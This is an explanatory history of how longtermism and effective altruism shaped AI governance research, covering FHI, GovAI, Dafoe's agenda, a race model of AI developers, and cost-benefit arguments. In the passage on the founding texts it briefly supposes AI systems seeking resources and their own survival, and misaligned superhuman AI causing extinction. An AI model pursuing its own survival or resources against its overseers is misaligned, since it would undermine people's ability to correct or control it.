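# The longtermist origins of the AI governance research community

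## Longtermism, AI governance and the safety camp

Much of the research on how to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began in a few organisations with close links to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The best known of these organisations was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), AI governance grew from a small team based mainly at FHI into a worldwide network of think tanks and institutes. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his history is neither unbiased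 nor complete. Many researchers from that network have since moved into mainstream policy work. People disagree about whether these researchers still belong to what is often called the AI safety camp, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill drew the ideas of effective altruism together in Oxford, and a key early paper by Ord dealt with health programmes in poor countries, not AI. He showed that the programmes' cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who failed to compare them could easily lose 99% of the good the money might have done. Someone can accept that argument and give only to malaria charities, without ever considering the distant future. But Sandberg describes "substantial cross-pollination" between the movement and FHI. Effective altruists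 took up FHI's work on existential risk, and FHI's researchers adopted the effective altruist practice of choosing topics by asking where their own work would make the greatest difference.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. A catastrophe could therefore qualify without killing everyone. By Bostrom's account, a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be terrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

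### The longtermist argument

Modest longtermism holds that the long-run future is one important priority among others. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the much more demanding view that what matters most about our present choices is how they affect the far future. The far future here means everything from roughly a hundred years on.

The central argument for longtermism is an expected-value calculation. Suppose that humanity stays on Earth and lasts another million years, about as long as a mammal species might, with 10 billion lives in each century. That makes 10¹⁴ future people, or a hundred trillion. A policy that cuts the risk of near-term extinction by one in a million would almost certainly make no difference, but it would save 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. Greaves and MacAskill use a cut a hundred times smaller,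 one millionth of one percentage point, and get a million expected lives. They consider 10¹⁴ very conservative, and their main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds.

Almost all the lives counted in this sum are those of people who do not yet exist. If we count only the eight billion or so people now alive, the same one-in-a-million cut saves about 8,000 lives, which is good value only if the policy is cheap. The result also depends on giving a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Economists often discount the future by about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the hundred trillion lives, spread evenly over a million years, are equivalent to about 6.7 billion present ones, and the policy saves the equivalent of fewer than 7,000 present lives.

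A different worry is that nobody can steer events so far ahead. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, on which the effects of an action might fade or become so unpredictable that they no longer count in its expected value. They reply that some states of the world persist. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would not evolve a second time, but survival also tends to last. If the world might soon settle into one of these states, and we can change the odds of which one, the effect does not fade. They argue that advanced AI could create another persistent state, because a superintelligent system (or a dictator who controlled one) could hold power for as long as civilisation lasts.

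This is also where AI comes out ahead of the other causes. Greaves and MacAskill compare each option with malaria nets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Assuming 10¹⁴ future people, they estimate that $100 saves 0.00003 lives if spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids and 0.02 if spent on pandemic preparedness, both fewer than the nets. For AI they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent one in a hundred of those catastrophes, which gives 100 lives per $100, 4,000 times as many as the nets. But the AI figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% is well below the 1–10% that they report as typical expert judgment, but the effect of the $1 billion is their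 own estimate.

Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case for longtermism depends heavily on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Anyone who refuses to let such chances dominate a decision then needs further empirical claims, plausible but far from obvious, to reach the longtermist conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument survives changes to most of its assumptions, but they concede that the treatment of very small probabilities may be essential to it.

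Readers can follow the history without settling these questions. Someone convinced by the argument might leave global health for AI, and a donor might pay for the move. How many people in AI governance were ever convinced is a separate question, since people can also fear an AI catastrophe for the sake of those already alive.

### Broad and narrow AI governance

In the broad sense, AI governance covers all the rules for AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe led FHI's programme on the subject from 2017. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, first defined governance descriptively, as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. He then defined it normatively, as a good set of such processes, usually one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, kept both definitions,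 applied them to how people build and deploy AI, and added "safe" to the list of virtues. He also stressed that governance is much more than what governments do. Under this definition, a data-protection officer works in AI governance, and so does a trade unionist who bargains over scheduling software.

The narrow sense of AI governance covers the same tools but applies them only to advanced AI. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk from his time at Yale and FHI, Dafoe describes the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions for the beneficial development and use of *advanced* AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, calls this narrow field "advanced AI governance". There is no settled definition of "advanced", and the review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for such systems, including "transformative AI" and "frontier AI". It describes a community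 whose members have many different motives and disagree about a good deal, though many of them believe that shaping the effects of advanced AI is a top global priority. A longtermist will readily agree with that belief, but a defence official might too.

Even the narrow field is wider than the study of human extinction. Dafoe's 2022 chapter sorts the extreme risks into four clusters:

- inequality, political turbulence and authoritarian rule;
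- war between great powers;
- failure to control AI systems or to align them, that is, to give them the goals their users intend;
- the erosion of values such as privacy and safety under competition.

He writes that only part of the field explicitly puts extreme and existential risks first. The boundary between that part and the broader field was also porous by then. His chapter comes first in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, a general academic reference work edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues.

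The longtermist history is that of a few organisations within the narrow field. Besides FHI, they include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as an FHI programme and left the university in 2021; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which works on British policy towards extreme risks; and similar bodies that grew from the same networks. Most people who govern AI in the broad sense have never been involved with these organisations.

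### Two camps and four ties

Writers on AI often sort those who worry about it into two camps. The safety camp consists of people and institutions who share a concern about catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. The ethics camp consists of those who share a concern about present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power. Bostrom is usually placed in the safety camp, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over a paper on large language models, in the ethics camp. These groupings are informal, and some of the people so labelled object to the labels. Dafoe considers the idea of a conflict between two sides unhelpful and "often misplaced", because the research and policy work that different risks call for overlaps considerably. His chapter treats bias, alignment and control under a single heading. The work does overlap,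 but Dafoe was also building a field, which gave him a reason to define it broadly. Two groups can favour the same audit rule and still compete for funding and political attention for the risks that concern them.

Saying that a researcher "comes from the safety camp" can mean any of four things. She may share its *ideas*, for example that AI could cause an existential catastrophe or that the far future matters most. She may depend on its *money*, through a grant to her or her employer. She may have trained, worked or published with its *people*. Or she may *identify* with it, regarding herself as part of the camp and presenting herself that way. An organisation can have the same four ties, though its staff may disagree with one another.

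The ties often occur together, since funders tend to support people they know and agree with. But they can also occur separately, as two invented cases show.

A hypothetical civil servant is on a two-year placement in a technology ministry, and a longtermist foundation pays her salary through a fellowship. She applied because the ministry had no budget for the post, and she spends her days on procurement rules for hospital software. She thinks the argument about a hundred trillion future people is a trick with large numbers. Her ties to the camp are the funding and perhaps a few acquaintances from the fellowship. She does not share its ideas and would be annoyed if anyone called her a member.

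A hypothetical analyst works at a national-security think tank funded by defence contracts. He read Greaves and MacAskill as a student, accepts their conclusion, and chose to work on export controls for computer chips because he thinks they lower the risk of extinction. His reports discuss military advantage and never mention future generations. He has no longtermist funding or colleagues, and he tells people that he works in security policy. An outsider who checked his employer's accounts and his publications would find no evidence that he holds longtermist views.

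A count based on funding would include the civil servant and miss the analyst, while one based on an honest survey of beliefs would do the reverse. A researcher's topic does not establish their beliefs either. Dafoe told his audience that people often wrongly assume that anyone who attends to a technology's risks must think those risks probable, or the technology bad on balance. They need only think that attention could reduce the risks.

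Each kind of evidence therefore suits some ties better than others. Founding texts and research agendas show ideas, though only those that their authors chose to publish at the time. Grant records show who paid and often for what, but very little about what the recipient thinks. Careers, shared board members and co-authored papers show ties between people. Institutional histories can cover ideas, money and people at once, but insiders write most of them. Journalists and critical scholars have mostly traced money and people, and when they assign someone to a camp, they are applying their own label. A signature on an open letter shows support for that letter's demand, which people with quite different ideas may share.

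Identification is the hardest of the four to observe because it is partly private. Mission statements and staff biographies are good evidence of how an organisation presents itself. But if the word "longtermism" disappears from its website, the staff may have changed their minds or found that the word puts officials off. The only way to find out which is to ask them, preferably in an anonymous survey.

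## The founding texts and the arguments they made

### *Superintelligence* and the move to institutions

In 2009 Nick Bostrom began a book on existential risk, with one chapter planned on AI. Sandberg recalls the chapter "getting out of hand" because the risks from superintelligent systems were a much deeper subject than Bostrom had expected. It grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), which became a bestseller. While Bostrom was writing the book, FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and ran a study group that discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers.

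Much of the argument that AI is dangerous rests on two claims that FHI researchers worked out in those years. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so we cannot count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and surviving. Neither claim is about future generations, and anyone who accepts both has reason to worry about people alive today.

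Longtermism does more to explain why anyone took up the problem so early. Few mainstream thinkers expected rapid progress in AI at the time. Sandberg writes that FHI thought the most radical possibilities were worth examining, even if they were far off, because the risk was existential. Bostrom had given the reasoning in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. If a civilisation spread across the universe could hold a vast amount of value, delaying that spread loses some of the value, but a catastrophe beforehand would lose all of it, so safety matters more than speed.

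The early research was mostly technical, on questions such as how to confine a powerful system or keep it open to correction. According to Sandberg, FHI came to think that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and deploy AI safely was a separate problem. Parts of *Superintelligence* already dealt with the non-technical side. Dafoe later recommended four of its chapters to newcomers, covering how fast an intelligence explosion might unfold, whether the first project to reach it could gain a decisive advantage, what might happen if several projects shared power, and the overall strategic picture. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, he described his group as continuing FHI's earlier thinking about superintelligence, most notably Bostrom's book.

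### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how developers might skip a precaution they knew about.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, ranging from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

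The remaining variable is whether teams know everybody's capability, only their own, or nobody's. For each case, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Take the case where everybody's capability is public. Let Δ be the leading team's advantage in capability over the second team, and let *s* be the leader's safety level. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win the race, and its payoff would be its chance of success, about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking does not pay as long as

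*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can have without losing, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The second team could win by dropping its safety level to 0.05, but its expected payoff would then be 0.05, the same as if it stayed behind (0.25 × 0.2). If enmity falls to 0.4, the teams mind losing less, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%, even though the technology is no better.

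When no team knows even its own capability, each one weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly worse chance of success if it does win. With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), again with a ceiling of 1. The formulas in the paper also give an average chance of disaster for every case. With an enmity of 0.8 and µ = 1, they work out as follows:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
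|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 59% | 79% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that extra information does too. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble. The danger falls when µ is high, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. Extra teams reduce the danger in one case, when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

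Armstrong and colleagues base their practical advice on these variables. Governments and companies could build trust, share discoveries, merge their projects, or agree to take more safety precautions than they would in equilibrium. Secrecy might also help in some cases, though it can make trust harder to build.

These conclusions depend on the strong assumptions that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that gaining a unit of safety means losing exactly a unit of capability, and that only being first matters. The model shows how a race could end in a disaster that every team would prefer to avoid, but it cannot show how likely that is. The paper presents the model as a simple one that others could refine.

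Future generations do not appear in the payoffs, so a company that cared only about its shareholders could be one of the teams. Longtermism would enter through enmity, *e*. A team that expected a disaster to cost trillions of future lives should care very little, by comparison, about who wins, so its enmity should be close to zero. It would have a reason to race only if it also thought the wrong winner would misgovern the whole future.

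### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe drafted *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and published the first full version in August 2018. GovAI's annual report (2018) described AI governance as a field in its infancy, and the agenda was meant to orient people considering joining it. Dafoe distinguishes the field from AI safety, which covers the technical questions of how to build AI.

Dafoe asks the reader to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming and that, with a big push, it could have superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or military strategy. He then asks what we would wish we had found out beforehand. He divides the research into three clusters and compares them to the planning of a new city.

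The *technical landscape* corresponds to the price and strength of steel. Researchers in this area ask what AI systems could become able to do and how soon, how much time safety work would take late in a project, and whether outsiders could check that a system is safe. *AI politics* corresponds to the competing wishes of developers, residents and businesses. Its questions include when a state would take control of AI research or classify it, what could start an international race, and how much the size of the leader's lead matters. The last question applies the race model's Δ to countries such as the United States and China. *Ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan. It concerns the values that institutions should serve and the mechanisms that could make powerful states and firms trust those institutions.

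Dafoe says he concentrates on extreme risks because he is writing for people who give priority to extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He adds that these need not be the most important risks. He gives ordinary reasons for studying risks ahead of benefits: anticipating risks is often more urgent, markets are less likely to deal with them, and people dislike losses. He also tells researchers to choose questions that are important, tractable and neglected, the same three tests that effective altruists use to compare causes.

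Most of the agenda would still make sense without the longtermist premise. Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe, which are much the same as the four clusters in his 2022 chapter, and some depend on that premise more than others.

Robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, and extinction caused by misaligned superhuman AI would all be dreadful for people now alive, so a reader can want to prevent them without holding any view about the distant future. But when competition erodes values, competitors give up what they care about a little at a time and most of the loss falls on later generations, so someone who discounts the future heavily has much less reason to study this risk. Dafoe describes all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and says that they spill across both borders and generations. An economist would accept that description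 however much weight she gave to future generations.

Dafoe's definition of transformative AI also widens the field. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had reserved the term for AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe requires only radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He explains that this lower threshold lets the field contribute to the broader conversation about AI and learn from it, but risks diluting the field's efforts.

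FHI's other early work included reports whose importance did not depend on longtermism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, came out of a workshop that FHI organised, although Sandberg notes that FHI otherwise concentrated on risks that involve no human malice. Banks and police forces, for example, have reason to care about criminals using AI. Also in 2018, Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities which, in Sandberg's judgment, debunked several widespread misconceptions about competition between the United States and China. A trade ministry could have commissioned such a report for its own purposes. FHI may still have had longtermist reasons for hosting this work, since anyone worried about an AI race needs to know how close the competitors are.

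### The 2020 essay

Dafoe posted *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020. He wrote it mainly for longtermists and spent much of it trying to persuade them to take an interest in ordinary politics.

Dafoe observes that many longtermists come to the field from the superintelligence perspective and picture one or a few artificial agents far more capable than any human. He agrees that such an agent could be enough to cause an existential catastrophe, but argues that one could also happen without it. In what he calls the ecology perspective, many different AI systems, some more like services or corporations than agents, could together surpass human abilities. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems could change wages, surveillance and the military balance. He considers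 this perspective the closest to that of most economists and policy analysts.

These perspectives highlight what Dafoe calls structural risks. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one careless or malicious person. If AI does harm in the same way, a safety check just before release will miss much of it. He argues that longtermists should care because such changes can be existential risk factors, which raise the risk of catastrophe indirectly. Better sensors and autonomous weapons, for example, could make nuclear war more likely by upsetting deterrence. He compares these risk factors to smoking, since a policy that reduces smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

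A longtermist who accepts that it is uncertain what form the problem of governing AI will take has a reason to study nuclear deterrence or competition law, and to work with people who have never heard of longtermism. Dafoe wanted the community to be a "Metropolis", with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island". He appealed to the same uncertainty in GovAI's annual report (2020). The group's topics that year included antitrust, corporate patents and other intellectual property, and the history of economic growth.

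The essay also argues that the product model of research, in which a funder pays for written answers to particular questions, misses most of the value of AI governance research. Dafoe estimated that roughly 80% of the value came instead from training researchers, improving networks, and giving prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks. He gives no calculation for the 80%, so it is best read as a statement of how strongly he held the view.

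Dafoe draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that a detailed blueprint for controlling AI would almost certainly fail, and that the field should prepare experts who can adapt and who have trusted access to those in power. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for international control. But the negotiations of 1945–46 depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have put in a plan decades earlier.

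This reasoning also applies outside longtermism, and Dafoe himself compares it with the case for government funding of basic research. The longtermist part is the choice of whom to prepare, since he hoped to enlarge the field of people who care about long-term AI governance. The reasoning means that a paper's topic is a poor guide to why someone funded it. A funder might support a study of export controls mainly because its author would be useful in a ministry ten years later.

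### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman, who helped develop the race model, later argued that governments can justify much of what longtermists want without appealing to longtermism. The basic calculation counts only people who are already alive. If a catastrophe would kill 330 million people, about the population of the United States, a policy that cuts its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 330,000 lives in expectation. If a government values each life at $10 million, that is worth $3.3 trillion.

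Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the calculation with more cautious figures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use published estimates, mainly by Toby Ord, to put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% or more over a century, and at about 1.85% over a decade. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that these would cut the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

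Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the cut in risk saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Under less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

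Shulman and Thornley also make a political argument against relying on longtermism. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, almost any sacrifice by the present generation is worth a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that acted on this would have to raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps build sealed colonies to restart civilisation, and voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics, which they claim would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Refuges and other projects that do little for people now alive would get public money only as far as citizens were willing to pay for them.

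The weakest number in the calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that their measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. But on their cautious figures, the programme must cut the risk by about 0.06 points to break even, and a cut of 0.01 points would return only about $65 billion on the $400 billion spent.

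The case is also stronger for pandemics than for AI. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and Shulman and Thornley show that their pandemic measures would pay for themselves by reducing that risk alone. They admit that their AI estimates are the most speculative. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the spending, and on the cautious figures, spending that much would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a very modest requirement, but there are no past AI catastrophes to use in checking whether the spending would meet it.

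Another difficulty is deciding how much a life is worth. Health economists often value a treatment by the years of healthy life it adds. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts frequently cite, the whole programme would fail a cost-benefit test on the same cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure is out of date and never had a principled basis, and that many of the individual measures would pass even so.

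A longtermist can also deny that her view leads to extreme sacrifice. She may believe that future people matter as much as present ones and still think governments may not impose ruinous sacrifices on citizens for their sake, just as someone can value foreigners' lives equally without wanting to give away the whole national budget. This is a fair reply, but unlike cost-benefit analysis, it gives a finance ministry no way to decide where to stop.

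### Authors and colleagues

Shulman and Thornley's advice makes it harder to infer an author's beliefs from a policy paper. A longtermist who follows it will write about costs, benefits and living citizens, as would someone who rejects longtermism. Their 2024 working paper lists one of them as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and the other as a member of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, but most policy papers do not state their authors' moral philosophy.

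The founding texts are better evidence because their authors explained their reasons, but they are evidence only of those authors' views. *Racing to the Precipice* carries a notice that its views are not necessarily FHI's. Within FHI, Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that much safety research was wrong to centre on agents with goals of their own, and Dafoe said that his emphasis on conventional scenarios differed from some other longtermist work. The acknowledgements in Dafoe's agenda thank Bostrom, Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, but also the political scientist Duncan Snidal and the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, and commenting on a draft does not mean endorsing it. A researcher who joined one of these groups to study competition law may have agreed with Bostrom, with Drexler or with neither, and we cannot tell which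 from the founding texts.

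## From the Future of Humanity Institute to GovAI

### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI's earliest predecessor was the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016. Dafoe had been a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's undated biography *Allan Dafoe*. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, and the Centre for the Governance of AI succeeded the programme in 2018. When GovAI announced that it was leaving Oxford, it gave 2018 as its founding year and put the two earlier bodies in a footnote. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts from the Yale group, which makes the organisation ten years old.

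Several of the first members also came from Yale. A photograph in Sandberg's history, with a caption about the programme's launch, shows Bostrom and Dafoe with Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Roxanne Heston, Jade Leung, Laura Pomarius, Tanya Singh and Baobao Zhang. Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member of the Yale group. Zhang was a Yale doctoral student in political science who spent 2017–18 at Nuffield College, Oxford, according to her CV at Syracuse University. Flynn had a Yale law degree and, as Bostrom recalls, first came to FHI as a volunteer to help with the most basic office tasks. Leung completed an Oxford doctorate in 2019 on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as those technologies matured. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but several members of its new group had backgrounds in politics or law.

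GovAI reported that it had seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators by the end of 2019. Its first summer fellowship drew more than 250 applications and accepted five people. FHI as a whole peaked at around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Sandberg writes that the governance group eventually became FHI's largest team, but he doesn't give a date or headcount. The claim is plausible because the other staff either ran the institute or worked on many different subjects, including AI safety, biosecurity and population ethics.

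Much of the group's 2019 work resembled political science research. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI through the polling company YouGov. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer drew on the history of export controls to argue that these controls are a poor tool for technologies such as AI unless they are used carefully. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as investment in a conflict grows. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high enough.

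Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues considered a much stranger future, in which transformative AI might bring its developers an extremely large part of the global economy. They proposed a "windfall clause", under which developers would commit in advance to share a substantial part of their profits with the world if this happened.

GovAI addressed both policymakers and effective altruists. Its list of public appearances for 2019 includes testimony to the US Congress on Chinese AI by Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner, and talks at effective altruism conferences by Leung, O'Keefe, Brian Tse and Markus Anderljung. According to the same report, Garfinkel was examining the arguments for AI risk in internal documents, many of which the group shared with Open Philanthropy. GovAI published all this itself, so it was not hiding its connection to effective altruism from officials who looked.

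### Two accounts of the departure

GovAI left the university in 2021. In its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, GovAI said that Dafoe had an opportunity to take a senior role at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Oxford told the group that he could not hold a dual appointment, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre without one. GovAI therefore chose to become a nonprofit. It had already considered creating one to support "the longtermist AI governance community", mainly because a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead and more room to expand. Most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

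Sandberg writes that the group left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the Philosophy Faculty's administration, and he does not mention DeepMind. One FHI administrator invented a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Sandberg adds that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. This must have been a particular problem for the group, since its leader was a political scientist.

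The two accounts are largely compatible. GovAI's announcement also mentions administrative overhead, and a rule against dual appointments is the sort of restriction Sandberg complains about. The DeepMind job explains why the group left when it did rather than as soon as the freeze began. The freeze may help explain why the group did not find a new director and stay at Oxford, although neither account makes that connection.

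Sandberg's wording suggests that the group would have left even if Dafoe had turned DeepMind down. The announcement says only that the group had considered a nonprofit. That isn't enough to show a settled plan, since many organisations consider such things for years without acting.

The announcement is the better evidence on this point, because GovAI wrote it at the time about its own decision. But GovAI had reason to be tactful, since several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Sandberg was writing about three years later, as his institute closed, and had strong reason to blame the Faculty. GovAI praised Oxford as a "rich intellectual environment" in its annual report for 2020, but it had used the same phrase in the report for 2019, and staff could have enjoyed working with their colleagues while disliking the paperwork.

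Neither account gives the Faculty's side, though Sandberg concedes some points the Faculty might have made. He admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university, and "somewhat failed" to develop a suitable internal structure as it grew.

FHI never recovered from the freeze. By Sandberg's account, it lost lead researchers and a promising cohort of junior ones. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. These events are strong evidence that the conflict with the Faculty was serious, but not of how much it mattered to the governance group in 2021.

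GovAI separated from FHI gradually. When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, its acting director, Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI and head of FHI's own AI governance team. GovAI worked in the same Oxford building as FHI.

### The DeepMind conflict of interest

According to the announcement, Dafoe would remain a co-leader of GovAI while he worked at DeepMind. A commenter on the forum objected that regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, so GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over anything it did, "or avoids doing", about regulating AI companies. The commenter noted that GovAI's research agenda included the question of what legal tools a state could use to control such companies, and asked how a DeepMind employee's leadership would influence that research. The commenter later retracted a claim that Alphabet was obliged to try to maximise its share price, but said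 the main argument stood without it.

GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It described its policy work so far as "fairly (small c) conservative" and said it had seldom judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but expected to have a board on which no one sector among industry, policy and academia held a majority. People with a clear conflict would also recuse themselves from decisions, for example if GovAI ranked AI laboratories by how responsible they were.

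The policy that GovAI later published required anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong one to keep their opinions to themselves as well. Garfinkel had the final say on most matters. Dafoe became president, an advisory role, at the relaunch, and the policy names him as chair of the advisory board. GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations. The commenter welcomed the new rules but suggested that GovAI should permanently rule out company money, and perhaps require the whole board's approval for funding from any "non-EA source", which treated effective altruist money as safe.

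Recusal can keep a DeepMind employee out of a decision about a particular paper. It does much less to address the other half of the objection, that researchers might never propose a paper that would embarrass a colleague's employer. Still, in 2025 GovAI researchers argued for regulatory supervision of frontier AI developers, proposed a British regulator for advanced AI, and raised concerns about company policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's release.

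GovAI's 2025 report does not list Dafoe as a board member, although his Oxford Martin School biography describes him as one. The question of GovAI's independence remains because one focus of its work in 2025 was advising AI companies on their safety frameworks.

### The fiscal sponsor

After leaving Oxford, GovAI depended for about three years on a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status, and often its administration, to a project with no legal entity of its own. At the relaunch, GovAI thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum for the movement, for "temporary fiscal sponsorship". GovAI later named Effective Ventures (UK) as its sponsor on its website.

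GovAI's sponsor remained the same charity under a new name. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), the charity used to be called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre continued as one of the charity's projects, alongside GovAI, 80,000 Hours and several others.

During the sponsorship, Effective Ventures' trustees had authority over GovAI. GovAI committed to following its advisory board's recommendations, but they were not binding. MacAskill, who co-wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism", was a trustee until September 2023. Another trustee, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, was also on GovAI's advisory board at the relaunch.

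Leaving Oxford therefore brought GovAI legally closer to effective altruism. The practical effect is harder to judge, because a sponsor can handle payroll and contracts without influencing research. The trustees delegated daily operations to the head of each project, and GovAI stated that it operated autonomously from the other projects.

In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all the sponsored projects into independent organisations, and expected to wind the charity down afterwards. GovAI completed its separation on 15 November 2024. It therefore described 2025, four years after it left the university, as its "first full year as an independent organization".

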